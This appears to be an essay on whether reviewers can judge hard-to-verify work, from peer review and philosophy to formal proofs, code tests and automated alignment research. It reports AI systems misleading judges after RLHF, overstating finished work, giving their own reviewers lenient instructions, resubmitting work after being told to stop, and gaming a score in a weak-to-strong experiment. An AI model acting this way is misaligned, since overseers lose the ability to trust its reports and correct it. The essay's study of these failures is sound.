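Philosophers get plenty of reactions from their colleagues. These teach a reviewer what colleagues find convincing, which is useful only if the colleagues are right. Kahneman and Klein give an extreme example of misleading feedback. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between them, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A milder academic case would be reviewers who all mistake technical vocabulary for rigour, keep approving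 each other's papers, and take that approval as confirmation of their standards.

Philosophers get quick feedback on some mistakes. When a critic points out a contradiction or a hidden premise, the author can often see it at once. We should therefore expect philosophers to be better at finding these mistakes than at judging how much a thought experiment proves, and the disagreements among LMCA's raters fit that expectation.

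Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a reviewer can also work through an argument slowly. But nobody can examine every sentence of a long paper with equal care, so intuition still influences where a reviewer slows down. Confidence is a poor guide to when slowing down is necessary, because it often depends on how consistent the available information is, and a language model can easily write a consistent argument. Even weak evidence can produce a very confident judgement if it repeats itself.

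### Errors planted in papers

Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) reports a study in which 607 reviewers for the *BMJ* were sent three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors (29 per cent) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training after the first paper, in person or from a self-study package, but it made little difference.

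In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight weaknesses in a paper, and their reviewers mentioned two on average. The same year, Baxt and colleagues sent an invented paper to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal, and 68 per cent of them failed to notice that its results did not support its conclusions. Drawing an unsupported conclusion is an invalid inference, the kind of error that matters most in a philosophical argument.

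These figures somewhat overstate how much reviewers miss, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may see no point in listing the rest. But that doesn't explain why reviewers who didn't reject a paper found fewer errors. In Schroter's experiment, more than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that the researchers assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who didn't reject it. Any textbook on medical trials would cover the errors in these papers, whereas a reviewer of a conceptual argument often has no such textbook.

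### The order in which philosophers see cases

Philosophers often test moral principles against imaginary cases, such as a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. People tend to judge the diversion more harshly if they consider the push first.

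In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order of such cases influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced other academics and the general public. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. A philosopher might therefore attribute a principle to years of reflection when it partly depends on which case they read first.

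In a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case before answering. This didn't reduce the effect. It also wasn't smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had already held a stable view. Describing the same outcome as lives saved rather than deaths changed philosophers' answers as much as it changed other academics'.

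Both studies measured verdicts about cases rather than ratings of arguments, and the ratings may be steadier. But a reviewer deciding whether a thought experiment refutes a theory relies on the same intuitions. Researchers could test for this problem by giving different reviewers the same critiques in different orders. If the order affected the ratings, researchers would know that some ratings were unreliable, even without knowing the right answers.

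### Answers trained to win approval

Training a language model on human approval can produce outputs that exploit a particular reviewer's weaknesses, even if nobody intends this. Medical researchers don't usually try to do this in their papers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated outputs more common.

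The best-known experiment on this problem dates from 2024 and used small models, with 7 billion parameters each. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages and 10 students to judge computer programs. Each question about a passage had two possible answers, and the model argued for one of them. The judges had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program, and didn't know whether the output came from before or after RLHF.

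| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but the judges approved their outputs more often. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They were no less diligent with the later outputs. They used the full three minutes both times on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programming task.

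Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers easily noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so judges relied on running a few tests, all of which wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the trained model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

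The size of the effect is in doubt. In a 2025 post on LessWrong, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiments' code and attributed much of the result to bugs that made the training unrealistic. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence of the effect. They did not dispute that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The programming reward was also unusually easy to exploit, because a program had to pass only two tests.

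In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. Before the release, some expert testers had rightly said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their vague impression was hard to weigh against numbers. OpenAI released the update anyway because its formal evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

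### Ideas that looked better on paper

People can also overrate a model's work when nobody has trained the model to impress them. In one study, experts rated research ideas by Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas by human researchers, without knowing which were which. A follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ratings would hold up once people tried to carry out the ideas.

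Forty-three researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea about language models, on topics such as bias, coding and safety. The model produced 24 of the ideas and people wrote the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

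| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | Model ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with so few ideas, that difference could be due to chance. The larger fall is harder to dismiss, because random noise in the first ratings should have affected both groups, and the reviewers considered the projects equally faithful to the original ideas. The first set of experts had apparently overrated the model's proposals in particular.

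The original ratings were also poor predictors of how individual projects turned out. In most cases, an idea's score before the work was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. Among the model's ideas, those first rated more exciting even tended to get somewhat lower excitement scores after the work was done.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the study is weak evidence of how good current models' ideas are. It is still useful evidence about reviewers, because experts misjudged proposals in their own field until somebody had tried them. Nobody can try out a claim in moral philosophy in the same way. The nearest equivalent may be to develop the argument in full, with exact definitions and replies to the obvious objections, and review it again. That would expose some vague ideas, but the second review would still depend on the reviewers' judgement.

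### Write-ups that oversell the work

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the trickier parts of long, difficult tasks and then reported that they had finished. For example, Opus 4.5 left out substantial parts of a small research project without mentioning it. It usually admitted such omissions immediately when Greenblatt asked whether it had followed all the instructions.

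Greenblatt found the problem worse on tasks that are hard to check. Work that seemed to be going well later turned out to have achieved much less than it appeared to. On conceptual and writing tasks, where a program can't do much of the evaluation, the models barely seemed to try.

Using another copy of the model as a reviewer helped in fairly simple cases, particularly when Greenblatt told it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions of the work. On harder tasks, four problems kept coming up:

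- A model that launched its own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews.
- Misleading write-ups convinced some reviewers that the work had succeeded, occasionally even when their instructions named the exact type of cheating involved.
- Attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better, so reviewers' ratings could be a poor measure of progress.
- Reviewers often missed cheating that nobody had told them to look for.

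*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes agents that resubmitted identical work to try to get a higher score from a model judge, and kept doing this after people told them to stop.

Greenblatt's post mostly describes personal experience, not an experiment. Greenblatt uses models for unusually hard tasks, often without supervision, and expects the problem to be much rarer in ordinary programming. Many people at AI companies think current models are well aligned, and some users told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding agent oversells its work less. Both Claude models have since been superseded. Greenblatt gave a 70 per cent chance that this exact behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where human experts often disagree.

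Others have made the same complaint about newer models. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI published an article on whether AI can automate AI research, with the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

### Graders who know the job

Reviewers do better when they know the work well. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

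In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusion might have found it interesting. To recognise the mistake, a grader had to look at the experiment's setup and know what a sensible limit would be.

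Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, so the graders noticed shortcomings that the benchmarks didn't capture. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be poor substitutes for human graders.

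Epoch's staff come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. They do these tasks repeatedly, and they find out when a chart confuses readers or an experiment fails. The reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had a different advantage, having already worked on the same questions as the agents. R&D World reports that two agents each took the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers who had written that paper then reviewed the agent's work. They gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and criticised the weak experiments, unsupported conclusions and impenetrable prose.

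Two papers aren't enough to show how well reviewers do in general when they have written their own paper on the same question. Such reviewers may also be unfair to a different approach, and at least one of them was an author of the study. But the method could be useful in philosophy, because a reviewer who has spent months on a problem knows many of the tempting arguments that fail and is less likely to be impressed by one.

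### More reviewers and more time

Adding reviewers is the simplest way to catch more errors. If each finds 29 per cent of them, as in Schroter's experiment, and their chances are independent, two reviewers will find 50 per cent between them and three will find 64 per cent. The gain is smaller when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of noticing each error in one half and an 8 per cent chance for each error in the other half. Each reviewer still finds 29 per cent on average, but three together will find only 55 per cent, and most of the errors they miss will be the subtle ones.

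Extra reviewers also raise more mistaken objections. If each has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a sound argument, the chance that at least one of three will do so is 27 per cent. In medicine, someone can usually settle whether an objection is correct, but on a conceptual question the reviewers have to discuss it.

Discussion works best after reviewers have recorded their own ratings. Otherwise, the first or most confident speaker may influence everyone, and three opinions become little better than one. LMCA's raters followed this order. Discussion narrowed most of their large disagreements but couldn't fix a mistake they all shared.

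Reviewers are also inconsistent with themselves. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses, and the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It used no extra information, but it always gave the same diagnosis for the same scores. This suggests that reviewers should rate separate qualities of an argument and combine the ratings by a fixed rule. The rule would remove only some of the inconsistency, because reviewers would still have to judge each quality.

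More time helps reviewers catch some errors but not others. A reviewer who has an hour can look up a quotation or notice that a key word has changed meaning, which is hard to do in three minutes. Emery Cooper's ratings for LMCA moved much closer to the group's eventual view after she rechecked them. But the judgements of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study were no more stable after a pause for reflection, so extra time may do little for judgements that rest on intuition.

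Reviewers should spend some of that time on the work itself. The writer of a summary chooses what to emphasize, and Greenblatt's experience suggests that this can mislead even a reviewer who is looking for problems. A reviewer could read the argument first, write down what it establishes, and only then compare that with the summary.

### Help from a model

Critic models can find flaws that people miss, as the early experiments with summaries and code showed, and their strengths may differ from those of human reviewers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. A model could therefore check the details while a person considers whether the argument is worth making.

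Reviewers risk *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
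| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans when the suggestion was wrong. Reviewers of philosophical arguments may find it harder to learn when to ignore a model, because they have no equivalent of the biopsies that can eventually show radiologists whether they were right.

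Whether a model's advice helps reviewers overall depends on how often the advice is good. Suppose a reviewer reaches the correct verdict 70 per cent of the time alone, 85 per cent with good advice and 40 per cent with bad advice. The advice helps only if it is good more than two thirds of the time, since (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.85 − 0.40) = 2/3. Developers can measure all of these rates in radiology but not on conceptual questions. They can test a model on planted errors, but it may do worse on errors that nobody planted.

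Reviewers can reduce the risk by giving their own verdict before they see the model's. The model should then offer specific objections, each tied to a passage, and no overall score. A reviewer can check whether a passage contains the mistake described, but can only accept or reject a score. Keeping the reviewer's original and revised verdicts also shows how often the model changed the reviewer's mind. A second expert who hasn't seen the model's objections could compare a sample of the original and revised reviews without knowing which is which.

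## How checkable tasks differ, and whether skill carries over

Mathematicians miss errors too, sometimes for decades. In 2026, the company Axiom Math found a false assertion in a 1986 proof that one of the largest theorems in mathematics depended on. Axiom found it while rewriting the theorem's whole proof in Lean.

### A mistake from 1986

A *group* is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one after another always gives a member of the collection, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Finite groups break down into *simple* groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed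 dozens of AI agents, which produced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

Most of the problems found in the published arguments were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing conditions. But in 34 places the agents had to depart from the published record in a notable way. The most substantial case was the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, Cook (2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the 1986 proof relies on. The theorem is true, but Axiom had to supply a new proof.

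The theorem is about *unbalanced* groups. For any group *G*, let *O*(*G*) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A normal subgroup is, roughly, a smaller group inside *G* that *G* can be divided by.) For an element *t* that undoes itself when repeated, let *C*(*t*) be the group of all elements that commute with *t*, meaning they give the same result whether applied before or after *t*. *G* is unbalanced if, for at least one such *t*, *O*(*C*(*t*)) does not lie inside *O*(*G*).

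The 120 ways of rearranging five cards are an example. Let *t* swap the first two cards. The twelve rearrangements that commute with *t* are those that keep the first two cards in the first two places. *O*(*C*(*t*)) consists of the three that leave those two cards alone and rotate the other three. The full group's only normal subgroup of odd size is the trivial one, which leaves every card where it is, so the group is unbalanced.

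A counterexample in group theory is decisive because anyone who works through it will reach the same answer, but the philosophers who rated the Counterexample Game often disagreed about whether a counterexample worked.

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. A false assertion has no proof in Lean, so the agents couldn't carry the mistake over from the 1986 paper, however many mathematicians had accepted it. The new argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem only had to pass the same check, so nobody had to judge whether it was more convincing than the old one.

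This error was also especially hard to detect because the conclusion was right. The human experts in Recchia and colleagues' study usually failed to name the flaw in such arguments. A proof checker avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is plausible.

### What the kernel leaves to people

The kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, but somebody still has to confirm that it is the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a careless user might write it in Lean as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*." In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean will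 still accept it as a well-formed statement, although it can't be proved.

Checking that a statement is correct can take a lot of work. The definitions behind Axiom's statement of the classification take up about 5,600 lines, including definitions of 26 exceptional groups, most of which aren't in Lean's main, human-checked library. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of those groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it.

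That is good evidence that the agents didn't define one of the exceptional groups wrongly. If they had, the true group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and have no proof. It is weaker evidence that they didn't define one of the infinite families too loosely. If the definition let in every simple group, the theorem would be true and easy to prove, but worthless. Only a reader who understands what the definitions are for can rule this out.

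Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of those 290 pieces of code don't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed they did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it.

A Lean proof may also reveal little about the argument in the accompanying paper. An AI system that translates a faulty written proof can replace the bad step with a sound one, and Lean will then accept an argument that the paper doesn't contain. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports a mismatch between the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof still establishes its own theorem, but it doesn't show that the steps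 in the paper are correct. Translation into Lean therefore exposes errors in written reasoning only if somebody records where the formal proof had to depart from the text, as Axiom did.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Xena links to an account of a bug that affected Lean's soundness, meaning its ability to reject false theorems. Users can reduce this risk by running other checkers on the same proof. When its model Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used two independent checkers and limited the proof to three standard axioms.

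None of these tools would help much with a philosophical argument. Someone could write the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs in Lean with its two premises as axioms, and the kernel would accept the conclusion immediately because it follows from them. But the experts who rated the argument cared about whether the premise that all her beliefs are true is a moral claim in disguise. Lean can't check that, and the translator would have to take a view on it before writing the Lean version.

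### Code that passes its tests

Software tests are a weaker check than a proof because they cover only the cases their writers thought of. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, compared test results with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed all of the original developers' tests in 38 per cent of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was usable as submitted.

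The four submissions that passed the tests mostly did what the task required. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that each would have taken a person about 26 minutes to fix, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers spent on the whole task. Submissions that failed the tests had these faults at roughly similar rates. Four passes are thin evidence, but they suggest that passing the tests indicated little about qualities the tests didn't measure.

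A larger study by METR (2026) used actual maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four of them reviewed 296 changes by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68 per cent of these 47. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a rate of 34 per cent would score 50. Even after this adjustment, which raises the models' scores, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

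Some of the rejections were for style, but others were for code that broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The models, from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting might remove many of the faults.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different solution that works equally well can fail. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it examined, but it may be more common in other collections.

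Judging the qualities of code that tests don't cover is a fuzzy task in the sense of Bowkis and colleagues. No answer key exists for whether code is "readable" or "fits the rest of the code", and maintainers disagreed with their own projects' past decisions nearly a third of the time. Programmers who call software a verifiable domain are usually thinking of the part that tests cover.

### Where success is expensive to check

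Agents also seem to be more capable on tasks that are easier to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding an existing program or making code run faster. Progress on these projects was easy to verify. Agents were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgement.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

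Models are probably weak on these tasks partly because the results are hard to check, which makes the tasks hard for developers to use in reinforcement learning. But tasks that are easy to verify also tend to be more common in training data, to have clearer instructions, and to let an agent measure its progress and try again as it works. A comparison between rebuilding a program and planning a strategy can't separate these causes.

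### Two kinds of question in decision theory

Comparing tasks within one subject removes some of the differences. DTBench, the decision-theory test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, covers variations on Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a clear one containing £1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put £1 million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone, and has otherwise left it empty.

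In *evidential decision theory*, the right choice is the one that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, a player who takes one box can expect *p* × £1,000,000, and a player who takes both can expect (1 − *p*) × £1,000,000 + £1,000. Taking one box is better whenever *p* is above 0.5005. In *causal decision theory*, only what the choice can bring about matters. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both always yields £1,000 more.

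In Newcomb's problem, the question of what evidential decision theory recommends when *p* = 0.9 has a right answer, and any competent decision theorist will give it. But philosophers have disagreed for over half a century about which box a rational person *should* take, which is a conceptual question.

According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, each checked by a second expert, and 130 questions about a model's attitudes, which don't count towards the score. Random guessing would get 40 per cent on the first group. Claude Fable 5 scored 98 per cent, which leaves too few errors to show much about which of the strongest models reasons best.

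The best models of August 2026 still scored well below the estimated ceiling of 85 on LMCA, which includes contested arguments about decision theory. A model can evidently be better at identifying what every decision theory implies than at judging an argument for one of them.

The size of the gap is hard to state because 98 and 85 are on different scales. DTBench reports the share of right answers, while LMCA reports a correlation with noisy expert ratings. LMCA also covers subjects other than decision theory. A better comparison would use only LMCA's decision-theory arguments and test the same models on both what the theories imply and how good the arguments are.

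### Alignment research with a score

Alignment research contains both sorts of question too, and in 2026 Anthropic tried giving AI agents the sort that has a score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes an experiment on *weak-to-strong supervision*. A weak model acts as the teacher of a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

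PGR = (strong model's score after the weak teaching − teacher's score) / (strong model's best achievable score − teacher's score)

If a weak teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, and its strong student gets 75 per cent but would get 80 per cent with perfect teaching, PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing results on a forum and sending each idea to a server that returned its PGR. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

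| Where Anthropic tried the agents' methods | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tasks that the agents had not seen | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding tasks that the agents had not seen | 0.47 | Worse than no method |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system | No significant improvement | Not tried |

The agents also cheated. On maths problems, one noticed that the strong model's most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the model to give that answer. This earned a high score without any learning from the supervisor. The researchers disqualified the result because they knew what the score was supposed to measure.

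A more basic limitation is that the denominator of the PGR formula requires the strong model's best achievable score, which Anthropic obtained by training the model on correct answers. Conceptual questions have no correct answers to train on, so nobody can calculate PGR in the cases weak-to-strong supervision is meant for. The small teacher's mistakes may also differ from people's. A strong model might easily recognize the errors of a model with half a billion parameters, yet make the same mistakes as the human experts whose writing it learned from.

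The second experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train each fault out of a small open-weight model. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

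closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

An improvement from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap. For each fault, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks and tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. Closing half of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gives a mean of 0, so a method cannot succeed by mastering only one benchmark.

For all ten faults, the leading method also outperformed the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues had collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. They acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was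 the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In another test, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, they raised its score on behavioural audits to 65 per cent. The released model, which had Anthropic's full training, scores 72 per cent.

These are substantial results on faults that somebody already knew how to measure. The measurements still leave things out:

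- The agents had to avoid reducing the models' other abilities, but the check could detect only large losses. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every method passed.
- Some of the benchmarks rely on a model judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and scored the main audits. Such a score can't be more reliable than the judge.
- A fault that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to improve.

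The researchers confirmed cheating in only 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The researchers caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Teaching models to check their own work

If developers can train a model to find its mistakes in mathematics, the habit might extend to subjects without a checker. DeepSeek tried the first part of this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), using proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, which Lean can't read:

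1. Experts graded model-written proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier model learned to predict the grades and to list each proof's faults.
2. A verifier could predict a low grade correctly while inventing the faults, so another model checked whether the faults were real.
3. A third model learned to write proofs. Its reward depended on the verifier's grade and on how accurately it had assessed its own proof.

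Under this scheme, a model received a higher reward for acknowledging an error than for falsely claiming success. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students when given a lot of computing time for checking and revision. The best human score was 90.

The method began with human grades, so it doesn't strictly need a proof checker. The nearest equivalent in philosophy is the Qwen judge trained on LMCA's ratings. But mathematicians can usually agree on whether a step in a proof is valid, and they can check the proof to see whether a verifier invented a fault. There may be no such clear distinction between real and invented objections to a thought experiment.

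An approach that uses less compute is to insert artificial mistakes into correct step-by-step solutions and train models to notice and fix them, without training the models to make the mistakes. Wu, Kapur, Sahai and Russell tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction in Language Models* (2025) and found no significant improvement, even on simple artificial tasks. When a model did notice an error of its own, it often made the same error again.

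The models' own errors differed from the planted ones, and the models were much worse at correcting them, even when the planted errors were of much the same kinds. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model practises on its own mistakes, and a score shows which attempts recovered. The drop in performance is discouraging for conceptual questions, where planting errors is one of the few easy ways to get labelled examples. A model might learn to spot a deleted premise in an essay on free will and still overlook the kinds of bad inference it tends to make.

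### The argument over transfer

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) is optimistic that AI will keep improving outside mathematics and code. Todd argues that people who expect progress to stall there confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. In Todd's view, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, though more slowly, and models generalise from more checkable tasks to less checkable ones. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on the harder-to-verify tasks, but allows that conceptual reasoning may be among the slower areas.

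The rise in LMCA scores since late 2024 supports the claim about progress, but it supports the claim about transfer more weakly, because over the same period developers also built larger models and trained them on more text and more human feedback. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that extended thinking brought no clear improvement in judging arguments, which counts somewhat against transfer at that time. To isolate the effect of training on mathematics and code, researchers could further train a copy of a model on only those subjects, then have the original and the copy rate the same philosophical critiques.

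In the August experiment, methods that agents developed against several benchmarks carried over to new tests, but methods developed against a single benchmark didn't. If the same holds for reasoning, a model trained on proofs alone may learn habits that suit proofs, and one trained on proofs, forecasts, legal cases and experiments would be more likely to learn something general. But the new tests were also benchmarks with calculable scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether methods carry over to tasks that can't be scored.

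Developers might train a model on tasks they can check and hope that its competence extends to hard-to-supervise ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in finding out whether it has, since developers would have to judge the model's work on the tasks they couldn't supervise. Success on the checkable tasks can't settle the question. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a model has learned to reason well and that it has learned to reason in ways its graders approve of. If both possibilities predict the same high scores on every task the graders can check, more high scores should leave the developer's estimate at fifty-fifty.

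Todd's point about degrees suggests a partial answer. Many tasks fall between a Lean proof and a question about free will, because people can check them, but only slowly or at great expense. Developers could train a model only on questions they can score within a day, then test it on forecasts that take a year to resolve or research proposals that take 100 hours to carry out. A model that had only learned to impress quick graders would often do badly on these tests, so good results would be evidence that its skill extends beyond the training tasks.

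The answers to these tests all become known eventually, so the tests don't cover the hardest cases, which are questions whose answers are never known. A model could pass every test and still share its reviewers' mistakes on those questions.

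## Undetected errors in alignment research

AI companies hope to use AI agents for much of the research on keeping more capable AI systems safe. Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a chain in which people and Agent 0 work out how to align Agent 1 and gather evidence about whether they have succeeded. If the evidence is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then helps align Agent 2. The agents take over more of the work at each step.

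The evidence about each new agent goes into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The assessment could be a *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a risk report or one expert's judgement. Deployment is justified only if the estimated risk is low and the estimate is roughly accurate.

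Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents with no hidden goals, working with careful people, could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail, that Agent 0 is scheming and sabotages the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next agent. A developer with a wrong assessment may confidently deploy an agent that it would have known not to deploy if it had found no solution.

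### Three premises

The argument has three main premises:

1. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they rely on proxies.
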